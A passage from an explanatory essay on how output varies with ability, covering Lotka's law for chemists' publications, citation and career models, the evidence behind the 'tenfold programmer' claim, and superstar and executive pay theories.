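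Lotka's full table has far fewer highly productive chemists than the inverse-square law predicts. There were 71 with more than 30 papers, where the law predicts 137, and four with more than 100, where it predicts 42. Lotka missed this shortfall and wrote in a footnote that there were somewhat more very productive people than the law predicts. He may have been thinking of single cases such as the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, who had 346 papers in ten years. The law predicts only 0.03 people with exactly that number, so even one looks like an excess.

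The historian of science Derek de Solla Price later derived a "square root law" from Lotka's. As *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) states it, half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors. By this law, the 83 most prolific of Lotka's chemists should have written half the papers, but they wrote 18 percent. The top 1 percent wrote a sixth of the papers, so output was still very uneven, but much less so than these laws imply.

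### Power law or log-normal

Researchers have since tested the law in many fields, with mixed results. *Lotka's Law and Authorship Distribution in Coronary Artery Disease Research* (2021) estimated an exponent of 2.54 rather than Lotka's 2 for South African heart research, which would make authors with ten papers about 350 times rarer than authors with one. Even with that exponent, the fit was poor. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) reviews earlier work, including failures of the law in Indian government laboratories and a proposed inverse fourth-power law for library science. It also lists successes in the humanities and in map librarianship, but *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) had concluded that those results were probably mistaken.

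The main alternative is the log-normal distribution. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) finds that it describes the number of papers per researcher much better than a power law does. In a test of the fit, about half of the artificial samples generated from the fitted log-normal curve deviated from it more than the real data did. *Publish or perish* also reports a good log-normal fit for authors in INSPEC, a database of physics and engineering papers. It warns that a log-normal can be mistaken for a power law, and that two power laws joined together fit the same data very well.

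The choice of distribution affects whether average output is finite. If the inverse-square law held without limit, the average number of papers per author would be infinite, because authors with *n* papers would contribute in proportion to *n* × 1/*n*², or 1/*n*, whose sum over all *n* is infinite. A log-normal distribution has a finite average. It also suggests a possible cause, because multiplying many independent factors produces this distribution.

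### Shockley's eight steps

In 1957 William Shockley, a physicist who won a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, proposed such a cause. He had collected publication counts from several large laboratories. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical laboratory among these, where more than a third of the professional staff published nothing in four years. Lotka's lists omit people who published nothing.

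The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* explains the model. To publish a paper, a scientist has to

- think of a good problem,
- be able to work on it,
- recognise a worthwhile result,
- decide when to stop and write up,
- write adequately,
- profit from criticism,
- submit the paper to a journal,
- persist in making the changes the journal asks for.

If *p*₁ to *p*₈ are a person's chances of getting past each step, their rate of publishing is proportional to *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈. Someone whose chances are 50 percent higher than average at every step publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as someone with average chances.

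Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log(output) = log(*p*₁) + log(*p*₂) + … + log(*p*₈)

Output is therefore exponential in the sum on the right, and each rise of 0.69 in that sum doubles output. If the eight skills vary independently, the sum is roughly normally distributed, so output is roughly log-normal.

The share of people who reach 26 times the typical output depends on how strongly the skills are correlated. Suppose an increase of one SD in the logarithm of a skill makes a person 35 percent better at that step. About one person in 15,000 then reaches 26 times the typical output if the skills are independent, because few people are good at all of them, compared with about one in 11 if the skills are perfectly correlated.

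But the model does not relate the sum of the logarithms to a test score, and papers per scientist could be log-normal in all of the following cases. Suppose each SD of intelligence makes a person 5 percent better at all eight steps. Output then rises exponentially, by 48 percent per SD. If intelligence instead helps only with finding good problems, and does so linearly, average output also rises linearly. If it stops helping with that step beyond some level, output levels off. And if scientists differ mainly in how they cope with rejection, which matters for the last two steps, output may hardly depend on intelligence.

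The 26-fold figure is also limited because a probability cannot exceed 1. Nobody can be 50 percent better than average at a step where the average person succeeds more than two thirds of the time. If the average person succeeds exactly two thirds of the time at every step, someone who is 50 percent better never fails and cannot improve further. This limit applies to steps such as submitting the paper, but not to thinking of problems if a better scientist thinks of more of them.

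Collaboration also weakens the model. A reader of the blog post noted that scientists can make up for a weak step by working with someone who is good at it. A poor writer with a good co-author doesn't lose most of their output, so a person's own skills don't multiply in the simple way Shockley assumed.

Shockley also considered a second explanation, that thinking power is itself log-normal because mental associations multiply. That would tie output more closely to intelligence, but it is a guess about how thinking works. Testing it would still require measuring how thinking power rises with test scores.

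### Luck and a stable individual factor

Counting papers treats a trivial paper and a great one alike. Roberta Sinatra and co-authors (2016) therefore looked at citations and tried to separate luck from something stable about the scientist. Their model, which Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, sets out and criticises, is

*c*₁₀ = *Q* × *P*

Here *c*₁₀ is the number of citations a paper gets in its first ten years. *Q* is a fixed number for each scientist. *P* is luck, which varies from paper to paper but has the same distribution for everyone. With the same luck, a scientist with twice the *Q* gets twice the citations. *Q* and *P* are both log-normal, so a paper's citations are log-normal too.

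To estimate *Q*, researchers average the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtract the average logarithm of luck and convert the result back from logarithms, according to *Author Impact* (2020). The estimate is rough for scientists with few papers. If the logarithm of luck has an SD of 1, the standard error with ten papers is about 0.32, and an error of that size can make the estimate of *Q* 37 percent too high.

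Sinatra and her co-authors compared this with a model in which each paper's impact is a random draw from the impacts of all papers by all scientists. The random model fails because some scientists keep writing highly cited papers. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) adds that the model with *Q* correctly describes how the impact of a scientist's best paper rises with the average impact of their other papers. If only luck mattered, the impact of the other papers would not help predict that of the best one. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applies the model to other creative work and reports results consistent with those for scientists.

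This is good evidence that something about scientists persists from one paper to the next, but it doesn't show that ability is what persists. *Q* is an average of past citations, so it also reflects any advantage from a famous employer, a popular field or a gift for publicity. Simkin doubts that a talent factor is needed to explain citations and points to studies of misprints in reference lists, which suggest that scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations from other papers. Copying brings more citations to papers that already have them, whatever their quality.

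In a second paper, *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel* (2021), Simkin splits *Q* into true talent and an unrelated factor, which might be chance or skill at marketing. His example is Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem and is not among the 100,000 most cited scientists. The example shows that citations can fail to reflect a major achievement, and that comparing *Q* across fields is risky, since mathematicians get few citations in general. A single case cannot show how large the unrelated factor usually is.

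It is also doubtful that *Q* is stable. *Hot Streaks* found that a model fits a person's impact better if the individual factor rises for a period. A scientist's intelligence presumably does not jump for a few years and then fall back, so a streak probably reflects a good idea, a good team or a field that has just opened up.

### What happens when a star dies

If prolific scientists merely collect credit for work that others would have done anyway, their absence should make little difference. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, tested this with 112 academic stars who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Because nobody chose the timing, a change in the collaborators' output afterwards is probably due to the death. (If a star simply moved away or retired, the collaboration might already have been in decline.)

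The collaborators' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. MIT News reported that the decline was sharper for collaborators whose work overlapped more with the star's. Working nearby or being socially close mattered less. This suggests that collaborators lost a source of ideas, though the loss of a famous name on their papers could also have hurt them.

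A decline of a few percent per co-author adds up over a large network. The December 2008 draft covered 161 stars and 8,220 co-authors, or about 51 co-authors per star. At its estimated decline of 5 to 10 percent, the loss per star would equal the output of two and a half to five average co-authors, in addition to the star's own lost output. The estimate has changed with the sample, however. A 2007 draft with 137 stars put the decline at 8 to 18 percent.

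The effect on the whole field is less clear. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field but outsiders published markedly more. The working-paper version, which covers 452 deaths, puts the outsiders' increase at 8.6 percent. The outsiders' articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge the leaders of a field while the star was alive.

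So stars raise their collaborators' output, but partly at the expense of people who don't work with them. Counting the star's papers, or the collaborators' losses, therefore overstates what the field would lack without the star. We also can't learn from the deaths how output varies with ability, because Azoulay and colleagues identified stars by their achievements, and a star's position contributes to the effect of their death.

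### The same skew among equally able scientists

A very uneven distribution of papers can arise even if every scientist is equally able. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) derives Lotka's law from a process of growth over careers of random length, and a simple version needs only three assumptions:

1. Everyone starts with one paper.
2. The chance of publishing another in any short period is proportional to the number of papers a person already has, because past success brings grants, students and invitations.
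3. Careers end at random, at the same rate at which a single paper leads to another.

The share of people who finish with *n* papers is then 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). That gives 50 percent with one paper, 17 percent with two, 8 percent with three and 0.9 percent with ten. The figures for Lotka's chemists were 58, 15, 7 and 0.9 percent. The distribution follows a power law with an exponent close to 2 because output grows exponentially during a career, while the number of careers falls exponentially with length.

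Like Lotka's law, the model overestimates the number of very prolific scientists. It predicts 68 chemists with more than 100 papers instead of four, because it sets no limit on the length of a career. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals* (2020) finds signs in real data that authors who have published more in a journal are more likely to publish there again, and that the limited length of careers cuts off the tail of the distribution.

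The shape of the distribution therefore cannot settle whether scientists are equally able. Early success may come to the most able, and the advantage it brings would then multiply a difference that was there from the start. Lotka wrote that the form of such a distribution throws "little or no light" on what lies behind it.

Several other things widen the distribution, including the time available to publish. A chemist who began publishing in 1915 had two years to appear in Lotka's index, while one already active in 1907 had ten. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* objects that Lotka's law ignores such variation over time, including periods of inactivity, as well as differences between subjects. If a typical project takes three months in one field and three years in another, scientists of equal ability will publish very different numbers of papers. Lotka's chemists all worked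 in one broad field, so differences between whole disciplines can't explain the skew in his data, but differences between branches of chemistry might.

Teamwork also affects how many papers a scientist has, because a member of a large collaboration can appear on hundreds. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) finds that a significant fraction of the most prolific authors belong to large collaborations. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors greatly reduces this effect, but output remains highly skewed. *Causal asymmetry* argues that being productive attracts co-authors more than having co-authors raises productivity. Its evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from patterns in publication records rather than an experiment. Still, the two papers make it unlikely that teamwork explains most of the skew.

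Unlike dividing credit among coauthors, giving it all to one of them can exaggerate differences in output. Lotka credited each joint paper entirely to its senior author, so a laboratory head received the credit for many people's work. He conceded that Abderhalden had help with his 346 papers. Citations exaggerate differences further. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) that citations could be heavily skewed even if scientific ability is not, for instance if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations.

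### From the skew to the slope

The effect of ability on output depends on how closely the two correlate, as well as on the skew in output. If output is log-normal and the top 1 percent produce a sixth of the total, as among Lotka's chemists, log output has an SD of about 1.36. If ability is normally distributed and linearly related to log output, each SD of ability multiplies average output by e^(1.36 × *r*), where *r* is the correlation between ability and log output. The distribution of output is the same in every row of this table.

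| Correlation of ability with log output | Variation in log output that ability explains | Output multiplied per SD | Output at +3 SD, if average ability gives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 3.9 | 5,900 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.0 | 770 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.3 | 226 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 100 |

Inferring a steep curve directly from the skew assumes that ability alone determines output, as in the top row. With a correlation of 0.2, people three SDs above the average scientist in ability produce a little over twice as much as the average scientist, even though the most prolific 1 percent still write a sixth of all papers. Those prolific authors would be only about half an SD above average in ability.

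The table is also based on a curve in which average output rises by a constant percentage per SD of ability. With a low correlation, a straight line could produce the same concentration of output. If average output rose by 20 units per SD from a base of 100, and luck and other factors then multiplied each person's output by widely varying amounts, the top 1 percent could again produce a sixth of the total.

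Direct evidence requires matching scientists' test scores with their publications. Among the precocious students with the same level of degree, those with higher mathematics scores were more likely to publish, which is evidence against a zero correlation between scores and publication.

The Olympiad contestants are more informative because Agarwal and Gaule counted their papers. Among contestants with a doctorate in mathematics, each additional point scored was associated with roughly 2 to 3 percent more publications, or about 24 to 38 percent more per SD of contest score. If their publications were as uneven as those of Lotka's chemists, contest scores would have a correlation of about 0.2 with log output and would explain around 4 percent of its variation.

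The true correlation between ability and output is probably higher, because the contest measures ability imperfectly. If contest scores correlated at only 0.5 with the ability that matters for research, and predicted output only through that ability, the correlation would double to 0.4 and each SD of that ability would multiply output by about 1.7. This effect would be large, and it would be convex if each SD raised output by the same percentage, which Agarwal and Gaule assumed but did not test.

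## Programmers and the claim of tenfold differences

Researchers can give many programmers the same task and time them, which they can't do with scientists. The best-known claim from this research is that some programmers are ten times as productive as others. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean*, calls the tenfold difference between programmers with equal experience one of the most replicated results in software engineering. But much of the claim's early fame came from a single experiment with 12 people. People who repeat the claim also often don't say whether they are comparing the best programmers with the average or the worst.

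### The 1968 experiment

In the 1960s, many programmers handed their programs to a computer centre and waited hours for the results. Newer time-sharing systems let them work directly at a terminal. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) tested which arrangement made debugging faster.

Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs. One program had to solve algebraic equations typed in by a user, and the other had to find the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Each programmer then debugged one program online, at a terminal, and the other offline, with a two-hour wait for each result. Debugging ended when the program handled a standard set of test inputs without errors, and the hours spent waiting counted as debugging time.

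Debugging was faster online, but the differences between programmers were more striking. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

This ratio compares people who worked under different conditions. In *Programmer Variability* (1981), Dickey went back to the full data, which the 1968 article had only summarised. The person who took 170 hours had worked offline in machine language, while the one who took 6 had worked online in a high-level language. After separating these conditions, Dickey attributed a range of only about 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. He also traced the larger figure's spread from a panellist at a 1968 NATO conference to the trade press and then to textbooks.

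Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, made a similar correction. Comparing only people who had worked under the same condition, online or offline, reduced the ratio to 14 to 1, and leaving out the three who had used machine language reduced it to 9.5 to 1. Neither Prechelt's estimate nor Dickey's is precise, because both are based on so few programmers.

The original study's findings also concern bad programmers more than brilliant ones. Sackman and his co-authors noted that the long tail of the distribution was at the slow end, where one poor performer could use up as much time as 5, 10 or 20 good ones. They recommended finding ways to screen out poor performers.

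### Halves and quarters instead of extremes

Even under identical conditions, the ratio of slowest to fastest is a poor measure, because it grows with the size of the group. If completion times are log-normal and the programmer at the 75th percentile takes twice as long as the one at the 25th, the slowest in a group of 12 will typically take about 5 times as long as the fastest. In a group of 500 from the same population, the ratio will be more than 20.

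Prechelt therefore divided each group into a slower and a faster half and compared their median times. He did the same for the slowest and fastest quarters. The table gives his results for the 1968 experiment, using whichever condition showed the larger spread.

| Task in the 1968 experiment | Slowest to fastest, as published | Slowest to fastest, same condition | Slowest to fastest quarter | Slower to faster half |
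|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the algebra program | 16 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writing the maze program | 25 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Debugging the algebra program | 28 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Debugging the maze program | 26 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 |

He then collected 1,491 completion times from 614 people in 61 experiments or parts of experiments. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter, and the slower half usually took less than twice as long as the faster half. Differences were larger for writing a program than for understanding or modifying one. The 1968 results are unusually spread out by comparison.

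Most participants in the later experiments were computer science students, who probably differ less from one another than working programmers do. But Prechelt also cites a 1984 study by DeMarco and Lister, in which 166 professionals from 35 organisations did the same task, and the ratio between the halves was 1.9. A bigger concern is that some participants saved time by handing in worse work, so completion time doesn't fully describe how well they did.

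Estimates of the difference depend on which programmers are compared. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reports a ratio of 3.7 between the 90th and 50th percentiles, and concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. Prechelt (2019), in *The Mythical 10x Programmer*, writes that the answer to whether programmers differ tenfold depends "to a shocking degree" on what the question means. If the best programmer is about three times as fast as the average one, and the worst is a third as fast as the average, a claim of "nearly tenfold" is true when the best is compared with the worst but badly wrong when the best is compared with the average.

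### How much one programmer varies

A fast time on one task may reflect a good day or a lucky first idea. Researchers need to time each person on several tasks to distinguish these effects from lasting skill.

William Nichols of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University argues in *The End of the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) that common claims about some programmers being much better than others are misleading. He used data from a course that taught programmers to plan and measure their own work. His analysis, described in his blog post *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), covered 494 people who had completed the same ten assignments in C between 2000 and 2006. Most were professionals, and each assignment took two hours or more.

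In Nichols's study of 494 programmers, the slowest person on a single assignment took up to 55 times as long as the fastest. But the middle half took between 0.6 and 1.25 times the average, so their times differed by a factor of about two at most. Across assignments, the typical programmer's rank ranged over about half the group, and 482 of the 494 beat the average time at least once. Nichols concluded that about half of the variation came from differences between programmers and half from variation in each programmer's own times.

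Jørgensen reanalysed these data in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* and attributed only 37 percent of the variation to differences in the same person's performance. He found nearly the same share, 36 percent, among 20 experienced Norwegian professionals. His estimate may be lower because he used logarithms, which give less weight to a few very slow results. On either estimate, the lasting differences between programmers are real but smaller than a single test suggests.

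Jørgensen's estimates can be used to work out the size of lasting differences in speed between programmers. The variance between people in the logarithm of productivity is 0.22, so the SD is 0.47. If lasting speed is log-normal, a programmer one SD above average in speed is 1.6 times as fast as the average programmer, one at +2 SD is 2.6 times as fast and one at +3 SD is 4.1 times as fast. These are SDs of speed, not of tested ability. Only about one programmer in two million would be reliably ten times as fast as the average, but someone in the fastest 0.7 percent would be at least ten times as fast as someone in the slowest 0.7 percent.

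The extremes in Nichols's data fit this calculation well. Across all ten assignments combined, relative effort ranged from 23 to 393, a ratio of 17 to 1. The log-normal model predicts a ratio of about 19 in a group of 494. The group average seems to be 100, which would make the fastest person only about four times as fast as average. The slowest may not have been typical programmers, because the course included some managers who hadn't programmed for a while, as Nichols said in Changelog's *The 10x developer myth*.

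### Whether the long tail is slow or fast

Nichols and Jørgensen used some of the same data but seem to disagree. Nichols found that a few very slow performances caused most of the differences, while Jørgensen found a long tail of very productive people and recommended that companies look for them.

The disagreement comes from the choice of unit. Suppose three programmers take 2, 4 and 8 hours to do the same task. The slowest takes 4 hours longer than the middle one, while the fastest saves only 2, so the long tail is at the slow end. But in an eight-hour day they complete 4, 2 and 1 tasks, which puts the long tail at the fast end, because the fastest is 2 tasks from the middle and the slowest only 1. Output per day is the better unit for asking how much the best people add, but neither tail by itself shows that output rises convexly with ability.

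Jørgensen studied 21 tasks from four data sets, and output per hour was skewed towards high values in all 21. On average, the more productive half produced 2.4 times as much per hour as the other half. A log-normal curve or a power law with its extreme end cut off usually fitted best. Part of this spread comes from variation within each person, so he lowered the average SD of productivity from 55 to 35 percent of the mean. That reduction seems too large, because if 64 percent of the variance is between people, the SD between people is 80 percent of the total SD, or about 44 percent of the mean.

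He also tested whether productive programmers pull further ahead over time, as some models of scientific careers assume. Differences were no larger among experienced programmers, so they do not seem to result from early success leading to more success.

### Tested ability and programming speed

None of this shows how programmers' speed varies with their cognitive ability. To find out, researchers need to give programmers cognitive tests and time their work, and there is very little evidence of this kind.

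Sackman and colleagues gave their participants a written test of basic programming knowledge. Among the 12 experienced programmers, they found no detectable correlation between test scores and performance. In a second experiment with nine trainees, test scores correlated with grades in a programming class, but neither consistently predicted how the trainees did on the experimental tasks.

A non-significant correlation is weak evidence that ability doesn't matter when the sample is only 12, because it would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The test measured programming knowledge, which isn't the same as reasoning ability. Sackman and his co-authors suggested that a general skill matters early in a programmer's career and that specialised skills gradually replace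 it, but their samples were too small to test this.

Prechelt wrote in 1999 that nobody seemed to be working any longer on tests to predict programmers' performance. The analyses by Nichols and Jørgensen compare programmers' times but do not relate them to an ability test. Nichols told Changelog that experience had almost no effect on speed in his data. If anything, more experienced people were slightly slower, perhaps because the best programmers had moved into management.

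We can at least put a limit on the effect of ability on these tasks by repeating the calculation we did for Lotka's chemists, using a lasting SD of 0.47 in log productivity instead of their 1.36.

| Correlation of ability with lasting speed | Output multiplied per SD of ability | Output at +3 SD, if average ability gives 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 152 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 202 |
| 1.0 | 1.60 | 408 |

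Even if ability alone determined lasting speed, programmers 3 SD above average in ability would produce only about four times as much as average ones. At more realistic correlations between ability and speed, they would produce 1.5 to 2 times as much. The calculation again assumes that each additional SD of ability raises output by the same percentage, and the limit applies only to tasks that nearly everyone can finish.

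### Hard tasks and company records

On harder tasks, programmers may differ mainly in whether they can finish. In one of Jørgensen's data sets, 100 professionals from two companies each attempted five tasks, and only 15 delivered an acceptable solution to the hardest. The more productive half of those 15 was just 18 percent more productive than the other half, the smallest difference for any task he studied, but this comparison excludes the 85 who delivered no acceptable solution.

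A study that times only those who succeed will therefore show the least variation on the tasks where people may differ most. As with inventors, the share of people who succeed could rise convexly with ability even if skill rose in a straight line. No one knows whether the 15 would have scored higher on a cognitive test.

Company records also show larger differences than the timed experiments. Jørgensen cites a 2012 study by Bryan of almost 200 programmers who worked on the same application in one company over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77 percent of the tasks, about ten times as many per person as the rest. One programmer completed 8.3 percent, roughly 16 times the average.

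This is the best support for a tenfold difference in real work, but it may be weak evidence of differences in speed. Not everyone worked on the application full time, and a total over 12 years also depends on how long each person stayed. The tasks also differed. If a manager gives one person quick fixes and another a difficult redesign, the first will look more productive.

Jørgensen also describes a small web project that one developer finished in less than a week, with good quality, while others took several weeks or months. Such cases show that very large differences occur on single projects, but the same developer might not be as far ahead on the next one.

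### What counts as output

Time to finish is a good measure only if the finished programs are equally good. Dickey notes the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg's objection that the 1968 study checked only whether programs passed the test cases. The slowest of the finished maze programs took 13 times as long to run as the fastest. Nichols counted the defects that turned up in testing, but he told participants not to worry about every unusual case, so his times don't include much of the work of making a program robust.

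Lines of code are a worse measure, because a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. The algebra programs in the 1968 experiment all did the same job but ranged from 1,050 to 6,137 machine instructions. By that count, the programmer who wrote the longest produced about six times as much as the one who wrote the shortest. Shrikanth, Fahid and colleagues (2020) also found that programming language confounds comparisons of both productivity and quality, so a difference between two programmers may be due to the languages they used.

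Good work can also prevent later work, and timing studies don't measure this. Suppose one programmer finishes in 4 hours but leaves faults that take 10 hours to repair, while another takes 6 hours and leaves 1 hour of repairs. The first looks 50 percent more productive, but the second's work takes half as much time in total, including repairs. Nichols gives the example of a new trading system for the Mexican stock exchange, which had only minutes of downtime in its first year. He has a stake in this example because he credits the methods taught in his institute's course, but avoiding breakdowns is clearly a form of output.

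A program may also be fast to write and of no use to anyone. ACCU's *Testing Testing 1 2* (2020) points out that a high-performing programmer can have zero productivity from the client's point of view. Choosing the right thing to build can matter far more than building it quickly, and the largest claims are probably about that choice. The Google executive Alan Eustace said a top engineer was worth 300 times an average one, but an article in *Communications of the ACM* notes that he meant value, not the amount of useful code. Value depends partly on the employer, since the same improvement is worth much more in a product with a billion users than in one with a thousand.

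### AI assistance

The data from Nichols, Prechelt and Jørgensen predate the general use of AI coding assistants, so they show how much programmers differ without that help. Assistants could widen or narrow the differences, even if they save everyone time.

Suppose one programmer takes 4 hours for a task and another takes 8. If an AI coding assistant halves both times, the ratio stays at 2 to 1. If it takes over routine work that costs each of them 2 hours, they need 2 and 6 hours, and the ratio rises to 3 to 1. If it mostly helps with what the slower programmer finds difficult, saving the first programmer 1 hour and the second 4, they need 3 and 4 hours, and the ratio falls to about 1.3 to 1. An average time saving therefore can't show whether the gap has narrowed. Researchers would have to report savings separately for programmers who were fast and slow without the assistant, and count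 the time each spent checking and repairing the assistant's code.

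## Pay at the top: how small differences in talent earn large rewards

Pay at the top is far more uneven than any ability a test can measure. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, found that the median chief executive of a large Swedish company was in the top 0.1 percent of incomes but only in the top 17 percent on the army's cognitive test. Economists know several ways in which pay can climb steeply even though the quality of people's work does not, so we can't conclude from this gap that a little extra ability makes people vastly more productive.

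### One performer and a large audience

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen asked why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. He attributed the gap to what listeners will pay and how many of them one performer can reach.

Going to a concert takes time and travel, whoever is singing. Suppose these cost the listener €10 and the enjoyment is worth €20 times the singer's quality. A singer of quality 1.0 can charge €10 and a singer of quality 1.1 can charge €12, so 10 percent more quality brings a 20 percent higher price. Two evenings with a singer of quality 0.5 give as much enjoyment as one with a singer of quality 1.0, but the listener has to go out twice, which costs €20 and cancels out the enjoyment, so they would pay nothing for tickets. This is why people do not accept several mediocre performances in place of one good one.

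The better singer can also reach more people, because singing for 2,000 listeners takes no more effort than singing for 1,000. Only the cost of reaching more listeners limits the audience. In the table, this cost rises quickly in a concert hall, so the audience grows in proportion to the price. It rises slowly for a broadcast, so the audience grows with the fourth power of the price.

| Singer's quality | Price | Audience in a hall | Revenue from the hall | Audience of a broadcast | Revenue from the broadcast |
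|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | €10 | 1,000 | €10,000 | 1,000 | €10,000 |
| 1.1 | €12 | 1,200 | €14,400 | 2,074 | €24,900 |
| 1.2 | €14 | 1,400 | €19,600 | 3,842 | €53,800 |

A singer who is 20 percent better than another earns almost twice as much in a concert hall and more than five times as much from a broadcast. Revenue is convex in quality in both cases, and cheaper distribution makes it much more convex.

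Listeners' refusal to accept mediocre substitutes makes the curve steeper, but it would be convex anyway. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and Superstars*, points out that total earnings in Rosen's model are convex because more talented people produce more. If going out cost nothing and prices were proportional to quality, the three singers might charge €10, €11 and €12. In the hall they would take €10,000, €12,100 and €14,400, so the second increase (€2,300) would be larger than the first (€2,100). Perri uses imperfect substitution to explain why pay per unit of work might also rise convexly.

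The best singer's output is convex in her talent if we measure it as the number of listeners multiplied by quality. But most of that output is replaceable. If she retired and the singer of quality 1.1 took over her 3,842 broadcast listeners, each would lose €2 worth of enjoyment, or about €7,700 in total, compared with her revenue of €53,800. Some of Einstein's physics was replaceable in the same sense, because someone else would have found it a few years later.

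### Prizes for rank

In the same year, Rosen and Edward Lazear described a different source of high pay in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. An employer may find it hard to measure how much each manager produces but easy to see who did better. The employer can then fix two salaries in advance and give the larger one to whoever does better, even if the difference is small.

Suppose two equally able vice-presidents compete for a post that pays €600,000 a year, and the loser stays on €200,000. If each produces €400,000 worth of work a year, their combined pay equals the value of their combined output, yet the winner earns three times as much as the loser. Lazear and Rosen remarked that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although the person's skills do not triple that day.

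The gap between the salaries is there to make people work hard. A contestant weighs a little more effort against the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the gap. If luck has more influence on the result, extra effort improves that chance by less, so the employer needs a wider gap to get people to work as hard. If luck is normally distributed, doubling its standard deviation requires doubling the gap. A large difference in pay can therefore arise because the employer has trouble telling people's performance apart, although most people would infer nearly the opposite.

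In a superstar market, by contrast, how much better one singer is than another affects what each can earn. Two equally good singers would earn the same.

### Matching managers to firms

A manager's good decision is worth more in a large company than in a small one. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, and Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, built theories of executive pay on this observation.

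Suppose one firm is worth $100 billion and another $10 billion, and manager A would raise the value of either firm by 0.01 percent more than manager B would. The difference is worth $10 million to the large firm and $1 million to the small one, so the large firm outbids the small one for A. It must pay A at least $1 million more than B earns, because the small firm would offer that much, but it will pay no more than $10 million extra. When there are many firms, each close in size to the next, these two limits are almost equal at each step in the ranking, and the best manager's pay is the sum of all the small pay differences below.

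In the model that Gabaix and Landier use, each step obeys a simple rule:

extra pay for a slightly better manager = value of the firm × extra percentage the manager adds

They fitted the model to large American companies in 2004. The 250th largest was worth $25 billion, and median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million. A firm's value was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and pay rose in proportion to about the cube root of firm value.

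From these figures, Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the chief executive of firm number 250 with the best one in the economy for a year, at no extra salary, would raise the firm's value by 0.016 percent, or about $4 million. But the best chief executive earns 530 percent more than the one at firm number 250, or about $44 million more, so matching that salary would cost the firm more than it gained.

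The next table applies their formulas to other ranks.

| Rank of firm and chief executive | Value of the firm | Pay | Extra value added, compared with number 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $25 billion | $8.3 million | – |
| 100 | $63 billion | $11.3 million | 0.0076% |
| 50 | $125 billion | $14.3 million | 0.0110% |
| 25 | $250 billion | $18.0 million | 0.0131% |
| 10 | $625 billion | $24.4 million | 0.0147% |

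The manager ranked 100th earns $3 million more than the one ranked 250th, for talent worth an extra 0.0076 percent of firm value. The manager ranked 10th earns $6.4 million more than the one ranked 25th, for talent worth an extra 0.0016 percent. Pay is strongly convex in talent, although Gabaix and Landier assume that any given firm's value rises linearly with its manager's talent. All of the convexity comes from better managers running larger firms.

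The formulas are least realistic at the very top. They imply that the largest firm in 2004 was worth 250 times as much as the 250th largest, or more than $6 trillion, but no company was anywhere near that size. The 530 percent figure is therefore an illustration rather than a measurement of anyone's pay.

A simpler argument also shows that the differences are small. If a firm worth $25 billion could hire a better chief executive for an extra $25 million and chooses not to, its board must think that this person would add less than $25 million, or 0.1 percent of the firm's value. This argument doesn't depend on the details of the model, though it assumes that the board is sensible and that the better manager is willing to move.

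### Whether ability adds less at the top

"Talent" in this model means the percentage that a manager adds to a firm's value, and nobody measured it with a test. We therefore cannot infer directly from the model how a chief executive's output rises with ability. But the model has a surprising implication if we add an assumption about ability.

If the ability that matters for the job is normally distributed, and the market ranks a million potential managers by it perfectly, then number 250 is at +3.5 SD, number 100 at +3.7, number 25 at +4.1 and number 10 at +4.3. Based on the figures in the table, each extra SD of ability would add about 0.03 percent of firm value between ranks 250 and 100, but only about 0.008 percent between ranks 25 and 10. That curve is concave, which means that even in a job where pay climbs this steeply, equal gains in ability would add less and less to a given firm's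 value.

Gabaix and Landier state that if pay rises with only the cube root of firm value, talent must have an upper limit, with the top managers bunched just below it. A normal curve has no upper limit, so if ability is normally distributed, talent must level off as ability rises. This inference is fragile because it requires perfect ranking and the right exponent. Gabaix and Landier concede that errors in measuring firm size may have made their exponent too low, and a higher one would weaken or remove the limit.

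### How far to trust the estimate

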